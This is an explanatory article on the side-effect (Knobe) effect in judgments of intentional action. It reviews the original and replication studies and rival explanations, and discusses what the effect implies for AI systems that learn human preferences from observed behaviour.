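# The side-effect effect: how moral judgment shapes judgments of intention, and what that means for learning human values

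## What is the side-effect effect, and why would it matter for teaching values to machines?

The side-effect effect is a pattern in how people judge whether someone acted intentionally. A side effect is an outcome that an agent foresees but does not act to bring about. When a side effect is harmful, most people say that the agent brought it about intentionally. When it is helpful, most people say that he did not, even though he foresaw it and was just as indifferent to it. Many writers call this the Knobe effect, after the philosopher who first reported it. It surprised philosophers and psychologists because whether someone acted intentionally had seemed to depend on his state of mind, not on whether the result was good or bad. The effect also matters for artificial intelligence researchers trying to build machines that work out what people want by watching them, because the most familiar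 model of that skill is the human one.

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, ran the first experiment on 78 people in a Manhattan public park. He randomly assigned each person one of two short stories to read. In the harm story, the vice-president of a company tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits but will also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he does not care at all about harming the environment, he just wants to make as much profit as he can, and they should go ahead. They do, and the programme harms the environment as expected. The help story is almost word for word the same, except that "harm" becomes "help" and the vice-president's "but" becomes "and".

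Of the people who read the harm story, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while 23% of those who read the help story said he helped it intentionally. If people judged the two stories alike, a gap that wide would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments of this size. The chairman's motive, foresight and professed indifference are the same in both stories, so the difference must come from some aspect of the change from harm to help.

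People may think about companies and pollution in some peculiar way, so Knobe moved the story to a battlefield and tried it on 42 people, again in a Manhattan park. A lieutenant orders a sergeant to send his squad to the top of Thompson Hill. In the harm version, the sergeant objects that this will move the men into the enemy's line of fire and that some of them will surely die. In the help version, he says it will take them out of the line of fire and save them. In both versions, the lieutenant answers that he does not care at all what happens to the soldiers and only wants the hill. Of those who read the harm version, 77% said he intentionally put the men in the line of fire, while 30% of those who read the help version said he intentionally took them out of it. The percentages are rough because each group had only about twenty people, but the gap is again too big to put down to chance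 (p < .01). Cova, in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, lists later replications in other languages and with young children.

In both experiments, people also rated how much blame or praise the agent deserved on a scale from 0 to 6. Across the two experiments, the average was 4.8 for blame in the harm stories and 1.4 for praise in the help stories. People who gave more blame or praise were also more likely to say "intentionally", with a correlation of .53 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Knobe suggested that this difference between blame and praise may explain why people call harmful side effects intentional more often than helpful ones.

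The correlation is weaker support for that suggestion than it looks. Readers of the harm stories gave higher ratings and also said "intentionally" more often than readers of the help stories, so pooling the two groups creates some correlation by itself. The correlation also doesn't show what causes what. People might blame the chairman because they think he acted intentionally, say he acted intentionally because they already blame him, or do both because of something else they noticed about him.

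### Can anyone bring about a side effect intentionally?

Philosophers were already arguing about whether side effects can be intentional when Knobe ran his experiments. According to Alfred Mele's 2001 analysis, people never bring about side effects intentionally, while Michael Bratman had argued that they sometimes do. Because everybody uses the idea of acting intentionally, Knobe thought it worth finding out what people ordinarily say. He granted that this would not settle the argument, because people might regularly call side effects intentional and be wrong.

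Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, reached his position through a puzzle about video games. He was attacking what he called the Simple View, that anyone who does something intentionally must have intended to do it. He imagined an ambidextrous player playing two games at once, one with each hand. Each game has a target that is hard to hit, and hitting either earns a reward. The player knows that he cannot hit both, because the machines shut down if both targets are about to be hit. He tries for both anyway, which is sensible because it improves his chances of hitting one. Suppose he hits the first target, through skill and in the way he was trying to. Surely he hit it intentionally. On the Simple View, he must then have intended to hit it, and since he was trying just as hard for the second target, he must have intended to hit that one too. But it is irrational to intend two things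 that you know to be incompatible, and this player is not irrational. Bratman concluded that the player hit the first target intentionally without, strictly speaking, having intended to hit it.

If someone can do a thing intentionally without intending to do it, some side effects may be examples. Bratman describes a man who intends to run a marathon and believes that the race will wear down his sneakers. His conduct shows that he does not intend to wear them down. He intends to be at the track by nine, so he works out how to get there, but he doesn't work out how to wear down his sneakers or check on them to adjust his running. Still, if he notices the wear as he runs, and the sneakers are a family heirloom, Bratman thought we would say that he wore them down intentionally.

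Bratman's explanation was that people use the idea of acting intentionally both to describe and explain what others do and to pick out the things for which they can hold others responsible. He quoted Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, who had observed that nobody escapes responsibility for the bad consequences he foresaw by pleading that he did not want them. So a concern with responsibility can affect what counts as done intentionally. Bratman thought it should not affect what counts as *intended* in the same way, because intentions have regular effects on what a person plans and does next, and we would lose track of those effects if we attributed to him intentions he does not act on.

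Knobe's chairman is a harder case than the runner, who cares about the heirloom sneakers he is wearing out. Bratman left it open whether an agent can intentionally bring about a side effect he is indifferent to. The chairman says he doesn't care at all about the side effect, but most people still said he brought it about intentionally when it was bad. Knobe concluded that it is a mistake to look for one general answer about side effects, because people's answers depend on what the side effect is. Mele retracted his view in response to an earlier version of the paper.

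In 1997 Knobe and the psychologist Bertram Malle had published a study of what ordinary people mean by doing something intentionally. They found that people require five components, which Cova lists as belief, awareness, desire, intention and skill. Roughly, the agent must want an outcome, believe that the act will lead to it, intend the act, know what he is doing while he does it, and have the ability to achieve the outcome. Malle and Knobe had also concluded that people call an effect intentional only when the agent was specifically trying to produce it, a conclusion Knobe now called "too hasty". The chairman who helps the environment fits the 1997 account well enough, since he neither wanted nor intended to help it, and most people say that he did not help it intentionally. The chairman who harms the environment also neither wanted nor intended that effect, but four in five people say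 that he harmed it intentionally.

Other parts of the 1997 work have held up. Its first study found that people largely agree about which behaviours are intentional, and that giving them a definition of the word makes no apparent difference. Chandrashekar, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, repeated that study twice, with 46 and then 817 participants, and found the same. This makes it harder to dismiss the chairman result as confusion about a vague word. People seem to share an idea of acting intentionally and apply it consistently, but it is still unclear what that idea consists of.

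### Three questions about the chairman

An observer can ask three different things about the chairman, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

- **What was he trying to achieve?** Profit, in both stories. An answer to this question is a goal attribution.
- **What was his attitude to the side effect?** He says that he does not care about it, in both stories. Another chairman with exactly the same goal might have regretted the harm, or been pleased about it.
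- **Did he bring the side effect about intentionally?** An answer to this is an intentionality judgment. It is the only one of the three that Knobe asked for in 2003, and it is where the answers came apart.

People do keep at least some of these separate. In a follow-up, *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, Knobe gave the chairman stories to 63 more people in a Manhattan park. He asked some of them whether the chairman harmed (or helped) the environment intentionally, and others whether it was the chairman's *intention* to harm (or help) it. For the harm story, 87% said yes to "intentionally" and only 29% said yes to "intention". For the help story, the figures were 20% and 0%. Bratman's distinction allows for this kind of split, where someone does something intentionally without having the intention to do it. In *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action*,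 Knobe and Burra say that people seem to apply "intention" according to what they believe about the agent's psychological state, and "intentionally" at least partly according to whether they think the behaviour was morally good or bad.

Even when the question used the word "intention", which is closer to what the chairman was trying to achieve, 29% of people agreed for the harm and 0% for the help. In groups of about sixteen, that is roughly five people against none. Knobe did not report a test of this gap, and five people are too few to support a firm conclusion. But if the gap is real, moral valence (whether an outcome strikes people as morally good or bad) has some influence on what observers think a person intends, in addition to its much larger influence on how they use the adverb "intentionally".

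Knobe did not directly ask people in either paper what the chairman was trying to achieve. Asking would have had little point, because the chairman states both his goal and his attitude. In real life, observers usually have to infer both from what a person does.

### Learning what people want

Value learning means having an AI system learn what people value from their behaviour, words or feedback, rather than having programmers write those values down in advance. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks writing them down in advance is a mistake, because they are very hard to get exactly right and errors could be catastrophic. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) describes his proposal that machines should seek to satisfy human preferences while staying uncertain what those preferences are and looking to people for guidance.

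*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) illustrates what learning a person's values involves with the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies off a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains tuna. His action fits both explanations, so a system trying to learn from him needs other information. If it knows that Ben hates anchovies, for instance, it can infer that he probably picked up the wrong can. The system doesn't need to judge whether anchovies are good for Ben. De Font-Reaulx takes values to be psychological facts about a person, and lets readers substitute "desires" or "preferences".

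Now suppose that Ben also buys cigarettes, but only because he falsely believes that smoking has negligible effects on his health. Should the system help him to smoke? De Font-Reaulx raises a case of this kind and leaves it unanswered. This question differs in kind from the one about the can, and watching Ben at the shelf for longer will not answer it. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the general point that what people chose is logically distinct from what they ought to choose, and that no amount of data about their choices can establish what they ought to choose.

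This suggests doing the work in two stages. In the neutral first stage, the system finds out what people want without judging whether it is good. In the second, a human or machine decides which of those wants are worth promoting. Russell's choice of words shows the appeal of a neutral first stage. In a passage from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which Gardels reprints in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell says he would rather talk about human preferences than human values, because the first term "seems to steer clear of judgmental preconceptions about morality". He wants machines to learn to predict which life each person would prefer.

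This kind of neutrality requires that the entry for Ben not depend on whether the observer approves of him. His moral convictions, if he has any, still belong in the record because they are facts about him, like his taste for tuna. If we take Knobe's two chairmen at their word, they would get the same entry, showing a strong desire for profit and no concern for the environment either way.

According to *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022), a system cannot infer preferences from behaviour alone. Its programmer has to add assumptions, and some of these come from the human theory of mind, the everyday ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. The paper gives the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this is not a good thing. People rarely think to state such assumptions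 because they seem so obvious.

Researchers also check their models against the judgments of human observers. In an experiment from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), people saw an agent go to a donut store more often than to a vegetarian cafe. Most still inferred that he preferred the cafe, and so did the researchers' model, which could take into account how he planned. The paper treats such judgments as evidence against the simpler rule that people most value what they choose most often. That seems reasonable for donuts, because few observers have strong moral feelings about the outcome.

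The people in the Manhattan park did have such feelings, and they gave opposite answers about two chairmen who had the same goal and professed the same indifference. If moral disapproval also changes what observers think a person wants, then a machine that interprets people as those observers do will record their disapproval as a fact about what that person wants, before the step where moral judgment should begin. If disapproval changes only how people use the word "intentionally", the record may be free of this error.

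## How strong is the effect, and who shows it?

The first evidence for the side-effect effect came from 78 people in a Manhattan park. Results from samples that small often fail to replicate, and in the 2010s psychologists could not reproduce many of their field's published findings. The side-effect effect has replicated much better than most findings in psychology. In the biggest studies, the gap between the harm and help cases is wider than Knobe reported, although a few researchers have found it weak, missing or reversed.

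### Repeating the experiment

The largest test of the effect was part of *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), which repeated tests of 28 findings from psychology. The researchers registered their plans and had other researchers review the protocols before collecting data, which left little room for choosing an analysis based on its result. The project had 15,305 participants in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories, and about half of the samples received each experiment.

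In all, 7,982 people read the chairman stories and rated on a seven-point scale how intentionally the chairman had caused the side effect. The average rating was 5.34 when the side effect was harmful and 2.17 when it was helpful. Psychologists usually express such a gap as Cohen's d, the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Here the difference is 3.17 points and the spread is about 1.8, so d is 1.75. In the original experiment, d was 1.45.

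The increase doesn't mean much. The original study had only 78 people, so the 95% confidence interval for its effect was wide (0.79 to 2.77), and a yes-or-no question does not measure quite the same thing as a seven-point scale. But 1.75 is a very large effect by the standards of psychology. Across all 28 findings, the median d was 0.60 in the original papers and 0.15 in the replications, and only 15 of the 28 replications found a significant effect in the original direction.

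The direction of the effect was also very consistent. About 95% of the samples showed a significant side-effect effect, and none showed a significant reversal. The size was less consistent. Klein and colleagues attribute 93% of the variation in size to real differences between samples rather than chance, the highest share for any of the 28 findings. They caution that this measure tends to be high when samples are large, and by another measure the variation was modest. The size also differed significantly between samples from more and less Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, although they describe it as similar in both groups.

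A second project dealt with experimental philosophy, the field that grew up around experiments like the chairman one. For *Estimating the reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*, Cova, Strickland and colleagues selected papers published between 2003 and 2015, some because they were the most cited of their year and others at random. Twenty teams in eight countries then repeated 40 studies. Between 70% and 78% replicated, depending on the definition of success, compared with 36% to 47% in a similar project in psychology. Knobe's 2003 experiment replicated, as did the Hindi version that he and Burra published in 2006. Knobe was a member of the project, but it did not assign teams studies in which they had a conflict of interest.

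Cova and colleagues suggest that the field's high replication rate may be partly due to the kind of experiment philosophers tend to run. Most of the 40 studies changed something in the story itself, as Knobe's did, and 90% of those replicated. Four others kept the story the same and changed the circumstances in which people read it, for instance by giving them a distracting task, and only one of those replicated.

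### A random sample of Germany

Most researchers in this field have tested people who were easy to reach, such as students, passers-by or paid online volunteers. Such samples can show that an effect exists, but not how common it is in a whole population. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, therefore put the chairman stories into the 2023 wave of a German household survey that recruits its members at random. They analysed answers from 2,295 adults, who were randomly assigned to the harm story (1,152) or the help story (1,143). The stories were slightly shorter than Knobe's because of the survey's word limit. Participants first rated the chairman's blame or praise from 1 to 6, then answered yes or no when asked whether he had harmed or helped the environment "absichtlich", the German for "intentionally".

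In the harm group, 90.5% said yes, compared with 7.5% in the help group. The gap is 83 percentage points (95% confidence interval 80.6 to 85.2), compared with 59 in the Manhattan park. No earlier study of the original stories had found a higher share of people calling the harm intentional, and only one had found a lower share for the help. Some of the difference may come from the shortened German wording, or from something about Germany. Many of the earlier samples were also too small to give a precise estimate, and about half of their confidence intervals overlap with the German ones.

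If 83 points is roughly right, asking more people would not shrink the asymmetry the way it shrinks random error. A larger German sample would only give a more precise estimate of the asymmetry.

Average blame for the harm was 5.18, and average praise for the help was 2.44. Knobe had pooled the readers of both stories when he correlated such ratings with judgments of intention, but Schmidt-Petri and colleagues analyzed each story separately. Among people who read about the harm, average blame was 5.34 for those who called it intentional and 3.70 for those who did not. Among people who read about the help, average praise was 3.90 and 2.32, respectively. The two judgments are therefore correlated even among people who read the same story, though this still doesn't show which comes first. People who denied that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally still blamed him a fair amount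 (3.70 on average).

### Which Germans differ?

Schmidt-Petri and colleagues could look for groups with an unusually strong or weak effect because the survey already held a lot of information about its members. The table shows the clearest differences, in percentage points, after adjusting for the other characteristics. A negative number in the last column means a weaker side-effect effect.

| Group | Compared with | "Yes" for the harm | "Yes" for the help | Gap between them |
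|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation immigrants | Natives | −9.6 | +10.7 | −20.3 |
| People with a child under 9 at home | People with no children at home | −1.4 | +11.6 | −13.0 |
| Managers | Non-managers | +4.6 | −6.0 | +10.7 |
| Members of a religious community | Non-members | −5.3 | +1.8 | −7.1 |
| Women | Men | +2.5 | −2.2 | +4.7 |

Second-generation immigrants did not differ significantly from natives. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues suggest that newcomers may have different moral norms, or may understand the German words a little differently, and that both change with time in the country. The survey cannot separate these explanations. If the cause is moral norms, the lower figure is a sign that the effect depends on what people think is bad, but if it is language, we can learn little from the figure about how immigrants think of the chairman.

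Managers were more likely than other people to call the harm intentional and less likely to call the help intentional, but they gave about the same blame and praise. So harsher moral judgment of a fellow manager doesn't explain the larger gap in their answers about intention. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues think managers may find it easier to see the decision from the chairman's point of view, which is plausible but untested.

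They also warn that these comparisons are all exploratory. They had no strong predictions about which groups would differ and did not correct for the number of comparisons. With eighteen terms in the analysis, about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The difference between women and men does not pass even that threshold. Findings about differences between kinds of people also have a poor replication record. In the project by Cova and colleagues, only one of four such studies replicated.

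Even if all the differences in the table are real, they affect people's answers far less than the story does. Once we know which story a person read, everything else recorded about them hardly improves a guess at their answer. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues' model predicts the weakest effect for religious, first-generation immigrant men with young children, and even in this group it predicts that 71% would call the harm intentional and 43% the help. It predicts the strongest effect for native women in management with no religious affiliation, at 97% and 1%, although the sample contains too few such women for a firm conclusion.

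Personality made no detectable difference to whether people said "intentionally". This conflicts with several studies by the psychologists Adam Feltz and Edward Cokely, in which extraverts showed a stronger side-effect effect than introverts. In one of these, with 295 people from a representative American sample, extraversion correlated weakly with the size of the effect (r = .20), though the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance.

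The German sample is nearly eight times as large, which counts in its favour. But Feltz and Cokely gave each person both stories and a seven-point scale, so they could measure how far apart each person's two answers were. Each German participant answered one yes-or-no question, and more than nine in ten gave the usual answer. A small influence of personality would be hard to detect with so little disagreement. Extraversion seems to matter little, if at all, to whether someone shows the effect, but it may somewhat influence how strongly they show it.

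### Children and other cultures

The German survey left out children and adolescents, but Alan Leslie, Knobe and Adam Cohen had found the side-effect effect in young children in 2006. The effect therefore probably does not depend on what adults know about companies, pollution or legal responsibility.

The evidence from other cultures is more mixed. Knobe and Burra's study of Hindi speakers is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on a quirk of the English word "intentionally". But they recruited the speakers from South Asian clubs at Princeton and Yale, so the study is weak evidence about people who live in India.

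In *Variations in judgments of intentional action and moral evaluation across eight cultures*, Robbins, Shepard and Rochat (2017) tested eleven groups of adults from eight very different cultures. The effect generalised only in part. It was reversed in two rural, traditional societies, in Samoa and Vanuatu, where people were more likely to call the good side effect intentional than the bad one. Follow-up experiments suggested that the reversal may have to do with how people saw the main character's status, and that the meaning of the words was not responsible.

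This does not contradict *Many Labs 2*, whose participants came largely through universities and the internet, even in the less Western countries. Those participants probably have more in common with each other than with villagers in Vanuatu. But the result is evidence against the asymmetry being a fixed part of how all people understand action. If status is the explanation, people in different places may also see the chairman rather differently, even when the translation is faithful.

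The most direct challenge to the effect comes from an Iranian study, *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*. Rasouli Manesh wrote sixteen scenarios, eight with a harmful side effect and eight with a helpful one, and gave each to 26 university students, 416 in total. None of the scenarios showed the usual pattern, and Rasouli Manesh concluded that the effect had not replicated.

Whether 26 people per scenario is enough depends on the size of the effect. Suppose 26 students read a harm story and another 26 read the helpful version. If the true figures were 82% and 23%, as in the Manhattan park, a statistical test would almost always detect the difference. If they were 60% and 40%, it would detect the difference only about three times in ten. A study with groups this small could therefore easily miss a modest side-effect effect in any one pair of stories, but the group size can't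 explain why it would miss a very large one in all of them.

A bigger problem is that the statistics do not compare harm with help, which is the comparison that matters. Rasouli Manesh tests the harm and help scenarios separately and reports a significant chi-square value for each (106.87 for harm, 39.45 for help). A chi-square test checks whether answers depart from some expected pattern. The harm result could show, for instance, that students said "yes" more often than "no", or that their answers varied from one harm scenario to another.

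If the tests checked whether "yes" and "no" were equally common among the 208 answers on each side, the values would imply a split of about 86 to 14 for harm and 72 to 28 for help, without showing which answer was more common. They could therefore fit an ordinary side-effect effect, in which 86% called the harm intentional and 28% called the help intentional, although Rasouli Manesh's conclusion rules out that reading.

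The Iranian study also used new stories. Cova and colleagues distinguish direct replications, which follow the original method as closely as possible, from conceptual ones, which change it on purpose. When a conceptual replication fails, it is hard to know whether the original effect is fragile or the new materials did not produce it. The Iranian study is a reason to test the original chairman stories in Iran with a few hundred people and to compare harm with help directly. It does not outweigh *Many Labs 2* or the German survey, but it adds to the evidence from Robbins and colleagues that the effect may not occur everywhere.

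### One average, different notions of "intentionally"

Almost all of these figures compare one group with another, so they don't show how any one person would answer both questions. In 2007, the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Joseph Ulatowski gave each participant both stories. Roughly a third said the chairman acted intentionally in both, and another third said he did so in neither. Only the remaining third called the harm intentional and the help unintentional.

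Nichols and Ulatowski also asked people to explain their answers. Those who said "intentionally" tended to point out that the chairman knew what would happen, while those who said "not intentionally" tended to point out that he wasn't trying to make it happen. Both are sensible meanings of the word. Fiery Cushman and Alfred Mele later varied what characters believed and desired, and found that nearly everyone calls a side effect intentional if the agent wanted it, but people disagree about whether foreseeing it is enough. Cushman and Mele allowed that some people may have another concept of intentional action, in which foresight is enough only when the outcome is bad.

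People who think foresight is enough say "yes" to both stories, and people who require a desire say "no" to both, so neither group contributes to the gap between the harm and help figures. If nobody says "no" to the harm and "yes" to the help, the gap equals the share of people who would say "yes" to the harm and "no" to the help. That share is about a third in Nichols and Ulatowski's study. In Germany, where chance decided who read which story, it is about 83%, with 7.5% who would say "yes" to both and 9.5% who would say "no" to both.

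So a population made up only of people who always judge intention by foresight and people who always judge it by desire would show no side-effect effect. At least some people's answers must change with the outcome. These people might have a single notion of acting intentionally that requires less when the outcome is bad. Or they might have both notions and use foresight when they read about harm and desire when they read about help, which is closer to what Nichols and Ulatowski proposed. An 83-point gap fits either account, or a mix of people who fit one and people who fit the other.

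It is not clear why a third of people show the asymmetry in one study and five-sixths in another. Reading both stories may push people towards consistent answers. Feltz and Cokely found that people rated the harm as less intentional when they had read the help story first. But that can't be the whole explanation, because in another study they also gave people both stories, and the average ratings still differed widely, at 5.0 for the harm and 2.1 for the help on a seven-point scale.

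Feltz and Cokely also tried to identify what people mean by "intentionally" with a separate story, about a hunter who shoots a deer knowing that the noise will scare away an eagle, which he doesn't care about. People who said that he scared the eagle intentionally presumably think foresight is enough. On average, they rated how intentionally the chairman acted at 6.0 for the harm and 3.6 for the help. People who said that the hunter did not scare the eagle intentionally gave average ratings of 4.2 and 2.8. The first group gave higher ratings for both effects, but both groups rated the harm as more intentional than the help.

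Schmidt-Petri and colleagues conclude from the variation in their survey that there is almost certainly no single true explanation of the effect. That seems too strong. A single mechanism could produce different answers in people who disagree about how bad it is to harm the environment, and some of the unusual answers in any survey come from people who misread the question. The variation still matters to anyone who treats these answers as information about the chairman's mind. Two people may both answer "intentionally" to a yes-or-no question, one because the chairman knew about the harm and the other because she thinks he secretly wanted it, whatever he told the vice-president.

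## Does moral valence change how people see the mind, or only how they use the word "intentionally"?

Someone might also say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally without believing it. She may think that he wasn't trying to harm it and that the answer is strictly no, but worry that saying "no" would sound like excusing him. The philosophers Fred Adams and Annie Steadman proposed in 2004 that this worry produces the side-effect effect. On their view, called the pragmatic account, moral valence changes what people convey with the word "intentionally" but not what they think about the agent's mind. If they are right, the thousands of answers to the chairman stories are mostly evidence about how people use words in conversation, and only weak evidence about how they see the people they judge.

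### How "no" can sound like an excuse

People mostly ask "Did she do that intentionally?" after something has gone wrong, usually to find out whether she is to blame. As Knobe explains in his reply to Adams and Steadman, a speaker who answers "no" will therefore seem to think she is blameless, unless he adds that she is to blame. Philosophers of language call this an implicature, meaning something a speaker conveys that isn't part of what his words mean.

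The pragmatic account also has to explain why people readily say "no" about the chairman who helps. It can use a principle from *Moral Bookkeeping* (2023), that praise requires intending the good outcome but blame does not require intending the bad one. Suppose someone accepts this principle and thinks that neither chairman affected the environment intentionally. She can say "no" about the chairman who helps, because that answer suggests he deserves no credit, and she agrees. Saying "no" about the chairman who harms would suggest he deserves no blame, which she thinks is false, so she says "yes". Her answers differ even though she attributes the same state of mind to both men.

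A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting herself. If a host says "Some of the guests have gone home", listeners will gather that others are still there. But she can add "in fact, they all have", because "some" doesn't mean "not all". She can't cancel the literal meaning of her words in this way. "All the guests have gone home; in fact, three of them are in the kitchen" is a contradiction.

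If the pragmatic account is right, and people avoid saying "he didn't harm it intentionally" only because it suggests that the chairman is blameless, they should stop avoiding it once they can also say that he is to blame.

### Can the effect be cancelled?

Adams and Steadman tested this in 2007, as did Nichols and Ulatowski. Nichols and Ulatowski let people answer that the chairman was responsible for the harm without calling it intentional. Neither study removed the effect. Lindauer and Southwood (2021), who defend the pragmatic account in *How to cancel the Knobe effect*, concede this, but they suspected that the earlier studies had not let people condemn the chairman strongly enough.

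Lindauer and Southwood therefore ran an experiment with three groups. The first read the harm story and rated, on a seven-point scale, the bare statement that the chairman didn't intentionally harm the environment. The second read the help story and rated the matching statement about helping. The third read the harm story and rated a longer statement, which said that the chairman didn't harm the environment intentionally, but did so knowingly, is morally responsible and deserves blame. The two bare statements produced the usual asymmetry, but ratings of the longer statement did not differ significantly from ratings of the bare statement about helping. Lindauer and Southwood concluded that they had cancelled the effect.

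The longer statement makes several claims, but people had only one scale for rating them all. Someone who thinks the chairman acted intentionally and is very much to blame would find the start of the statement wrong and the rest right, and she may well agree with it overall.

Critics followed this up in 2022 with three studies of the harm story. In one, 67 people ranked four statements, which covered every combination of intentional or not with blameworthy or not. The blaming statements all included the word "knowingly". Ranking let people condemn the chairman without having to say he acted intentionally. About 52% ranked first the statement that he acted intentionally and was to blame. Only 21% ranked first the statement that he did not act intentionally but was to blame, which is the view the pragmatic account predicts most people hold.

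In another of the studies, 54 people first rated a statement that the chairman knowingly harmed the environment and deserves blame, and then rated a separate statement that he harmed it intentionally. Although they had already condemned him in the first rating, they still tended to agree with the second statement. None accepted the first statement and rejected the second.

The pragmatic account is testable because it predicts that giving people other ways to blame the chairman will cancel the effect. A defender could reply that "intentionally" makes the condemnation harsher, so people who are angry enough will use it even after they have blamed him in other words. That is possible, but a defender who says this gives up the prediction.

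In the remaining study, 50 of the 250 participants rated all four statements and the others rated one each. Seeing the alternatives made no significant difference to the ratings, which again counts against the pragmatic account. But 25 of the 50 people who saw all four appeared to contradict themselves by agreeing both that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and was to blame, and that he did not harm it intentionally but was to blame.

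The word "but" may explain this. "Not intentionally, but knowingly" sets the two adverbs against each other, so a reader may take "intentionally" in a narrow sense that requires wanting the outcome. "Intentionally, and knowingly" creates no such contrast, so the reader may use a wider sense in which foresight can be enough. These are the two meanings that Nichols and Ulatowski found. The 50 raters' responses suggest that one person can have both and switch between them within a minute. In *Conflicting Intuitions*, Knobe similarly argues that opposite reactions to philosophical thought experiments mostly conflict within individual people rather than between groups.

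If that is right, Lindauer and Southwood found that wording can lead many people to accept "he didn't harm it intentionally", but they haven't shown that those people believed this all along.

### Autistic participants

People who are less alert to what a remark implies should be less influenced by a worry about sounding too lenient. Jones (2009), in *The good, the bad and the intentional*, reports that Knobe used this point against Adams and Steadman. Knobe cited work by Tiziana Zalla, then unpublished, in which autistic people showed the side-effect effect despite their difficulties with what speakers leave unsaid.

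The early evidence came from small samples, such as the 20 autistic participants in Zalla and Leboyer's 2011 study. Hernández-Conde and Vicente (2025), in *Assessing the Knobe Effect in Autistic and Non-Autistic Individuals*, tested 99 autistic adults. Of those who read the harm story, 92% called the harm intentional, while 13% of those who read the help story called the help intentional. Among 99 non-autistic adults, the figures were 82% and 12%. We shouldn't make much of the slightly larger gap in the autistic group, because its members were native English speakers who took part online, while most of the non-autistic adults were native Spanish speakers at Spanish universities who read the stories in English. But the effect in the autistic group is very large even without a comparison.

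How much this weakens the pragmatic account depends on whether these participants were less sensitive to implicature. Hernández-Conde and Vicente chose them because they reported an autism diagnosis, and autistic adults vary widely in how they handle conversation. Many of them may know that "he didn't mean to" sounds like an excuse.

A story with no moral content gives another reason for caution. Joe wants the largest smoothie in the shop. The cashier warns him that it now costs a dollar more, and he replies that he doesn't care, he just wants the biggest one they have. Most people say that Joe paid the extra dollar intentionally. *The free cup and the extra dollar* (AG, 2011) quotes the philosopher Edouard Machery, who reports that he and Zalla found the opposite judgment among people with Asperger syndrome, a diagnosis that doctors then gave for a mild form of autism.

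So autistic people seem to use "intentionally" somewhat differently, at least when the agent accepts a cost to get what he wants. They may agree with everyone else about the chairman but for different reasons, in which case their answers would tell us less about why other people say he harmed the environment intentionally.

### Did he do it "knowingly"?

Steve Guglielmo and Bertram Malle, Knobe's co-author on the 1997 study, raised a more serious problem for Knobe in *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* (2010). Most researchers had asked only whether the agent acted "intentionally". In the last two of their six studies, Guglielmo and Malle let people choose among several descriptions of what the agent had done. People rarely chose one in which he intentionally brought about the harmful side effect. They distinguished between doing something knowingly and doing it intentionally, even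 when the action was immoral. Guglielmo and Malle concluded that blame does not affect intentionality judgments.

These studies do show that a "yes" to Knobe's question is a poor guide to what someone thinks about the chairman. Many people who say "yes" would apparently prefer to say that he knew about the harm and went ahead anyway. If they can only accept or reject the word "intentionally", accepting it may be the closest they can get to saying that. A researcher who took every "yes" to mean "he was trying to harm the environment" would be wrong about many of them.

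But choosing the best description doesn't mean rejecting the others. Someone asked whether "square" or "rectangle" better describes a square will say "square" without denying that it is a rectangle. The 2022 ranking study fits this reading. Both of its main statements described the harm as knowing and blameworthy, so people could say "intentionally" without giving up "knowingly", and about two-thirds ranked the statement that called the harm intentional above the one that denied it.

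Guglielmo and Malle's result also leaves the asymmetry unexplained. In one version of the story the chairman knows the programme will help the environment, and in the other he knows just as surely that it will harm it. If "intentionally" just meant "knowingly", people would use it in both versions, but only about one in five say he helped intentionally. Foresight must count for more when the outcome is bad. It may count for more in people's idea of acting intentionally, or only in what they think is worth pointing out.

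### Taking the word away

If the side-effect effect were only about the word "intentionally", it should disappear when researchers leave the word out. Knobe tried this in 2004, in the same reply to Adams and Steadman. He assumed that we explain only intentional actions by the agent's reasons. If I trip on my way to the fridge, it is wrong to say that I tripped in order to get a beer, because I did not trip intentionally. So if people accept that someone did one thing "in order to" achieve another, they presumably think he did it intentionally, even if nobody asked them whether he did.

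Knobe gave the chairman stories to 77 people in a Manhattan park and asked them to rate the statement that the chairman harmed (or helped) the environment "in order to increase profits", from −3 ("sounds wrong") to +3 ("sounds right"). The average rating was +0.6 for the harm and −1 for the help. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in a hundred such experiments.

This is a good test of the pragmatic account because saying that a sentence sounds odd doesn't excuse anybody. The result is weaker evidence about what people think, because an average of +0.6 is barely on the "right" side of the scale. Some people may also have heard the sentence as shorthand for "he started a programme that harmed the environment in order to increase profits", which is true. But the same reading is available for the help story, and people were reluctant to accept the sentence there.

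Knobe and Dean Pettit went on to test other words. In *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist*, Knobe reports that people tend to agree that the chairman *decided* to harm the environment and to disagree that he decided to help it. He finds the same pattern for "desire", "in favor of", "advocating" and several other expressions. He thinks this breadth matters because a critic could reasonably attribute the asymmetry to the word "intentionally" if no other word showed it, but not if all the words we use for the mind do.

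This is a good argument against explanations that rely on some peculiarity of "intentionally", but a weaker one against the pragmatic account. People also defend someone by saying "he never decided to harm anyone" or "he wasn't in favour of it", so Adams and Steadman could say that we would expect the same asymmetry for "decided" and "in favour".

### What did the chairman know?

James Beebe and Wesley Buckwalter asked people in 2010 whether the chairman *knew* that the programme would harm (or help) the environment. People were more willing to say that he knew about the harm than about the help (d = 0.74), even though the vice-president tells him in both stories.

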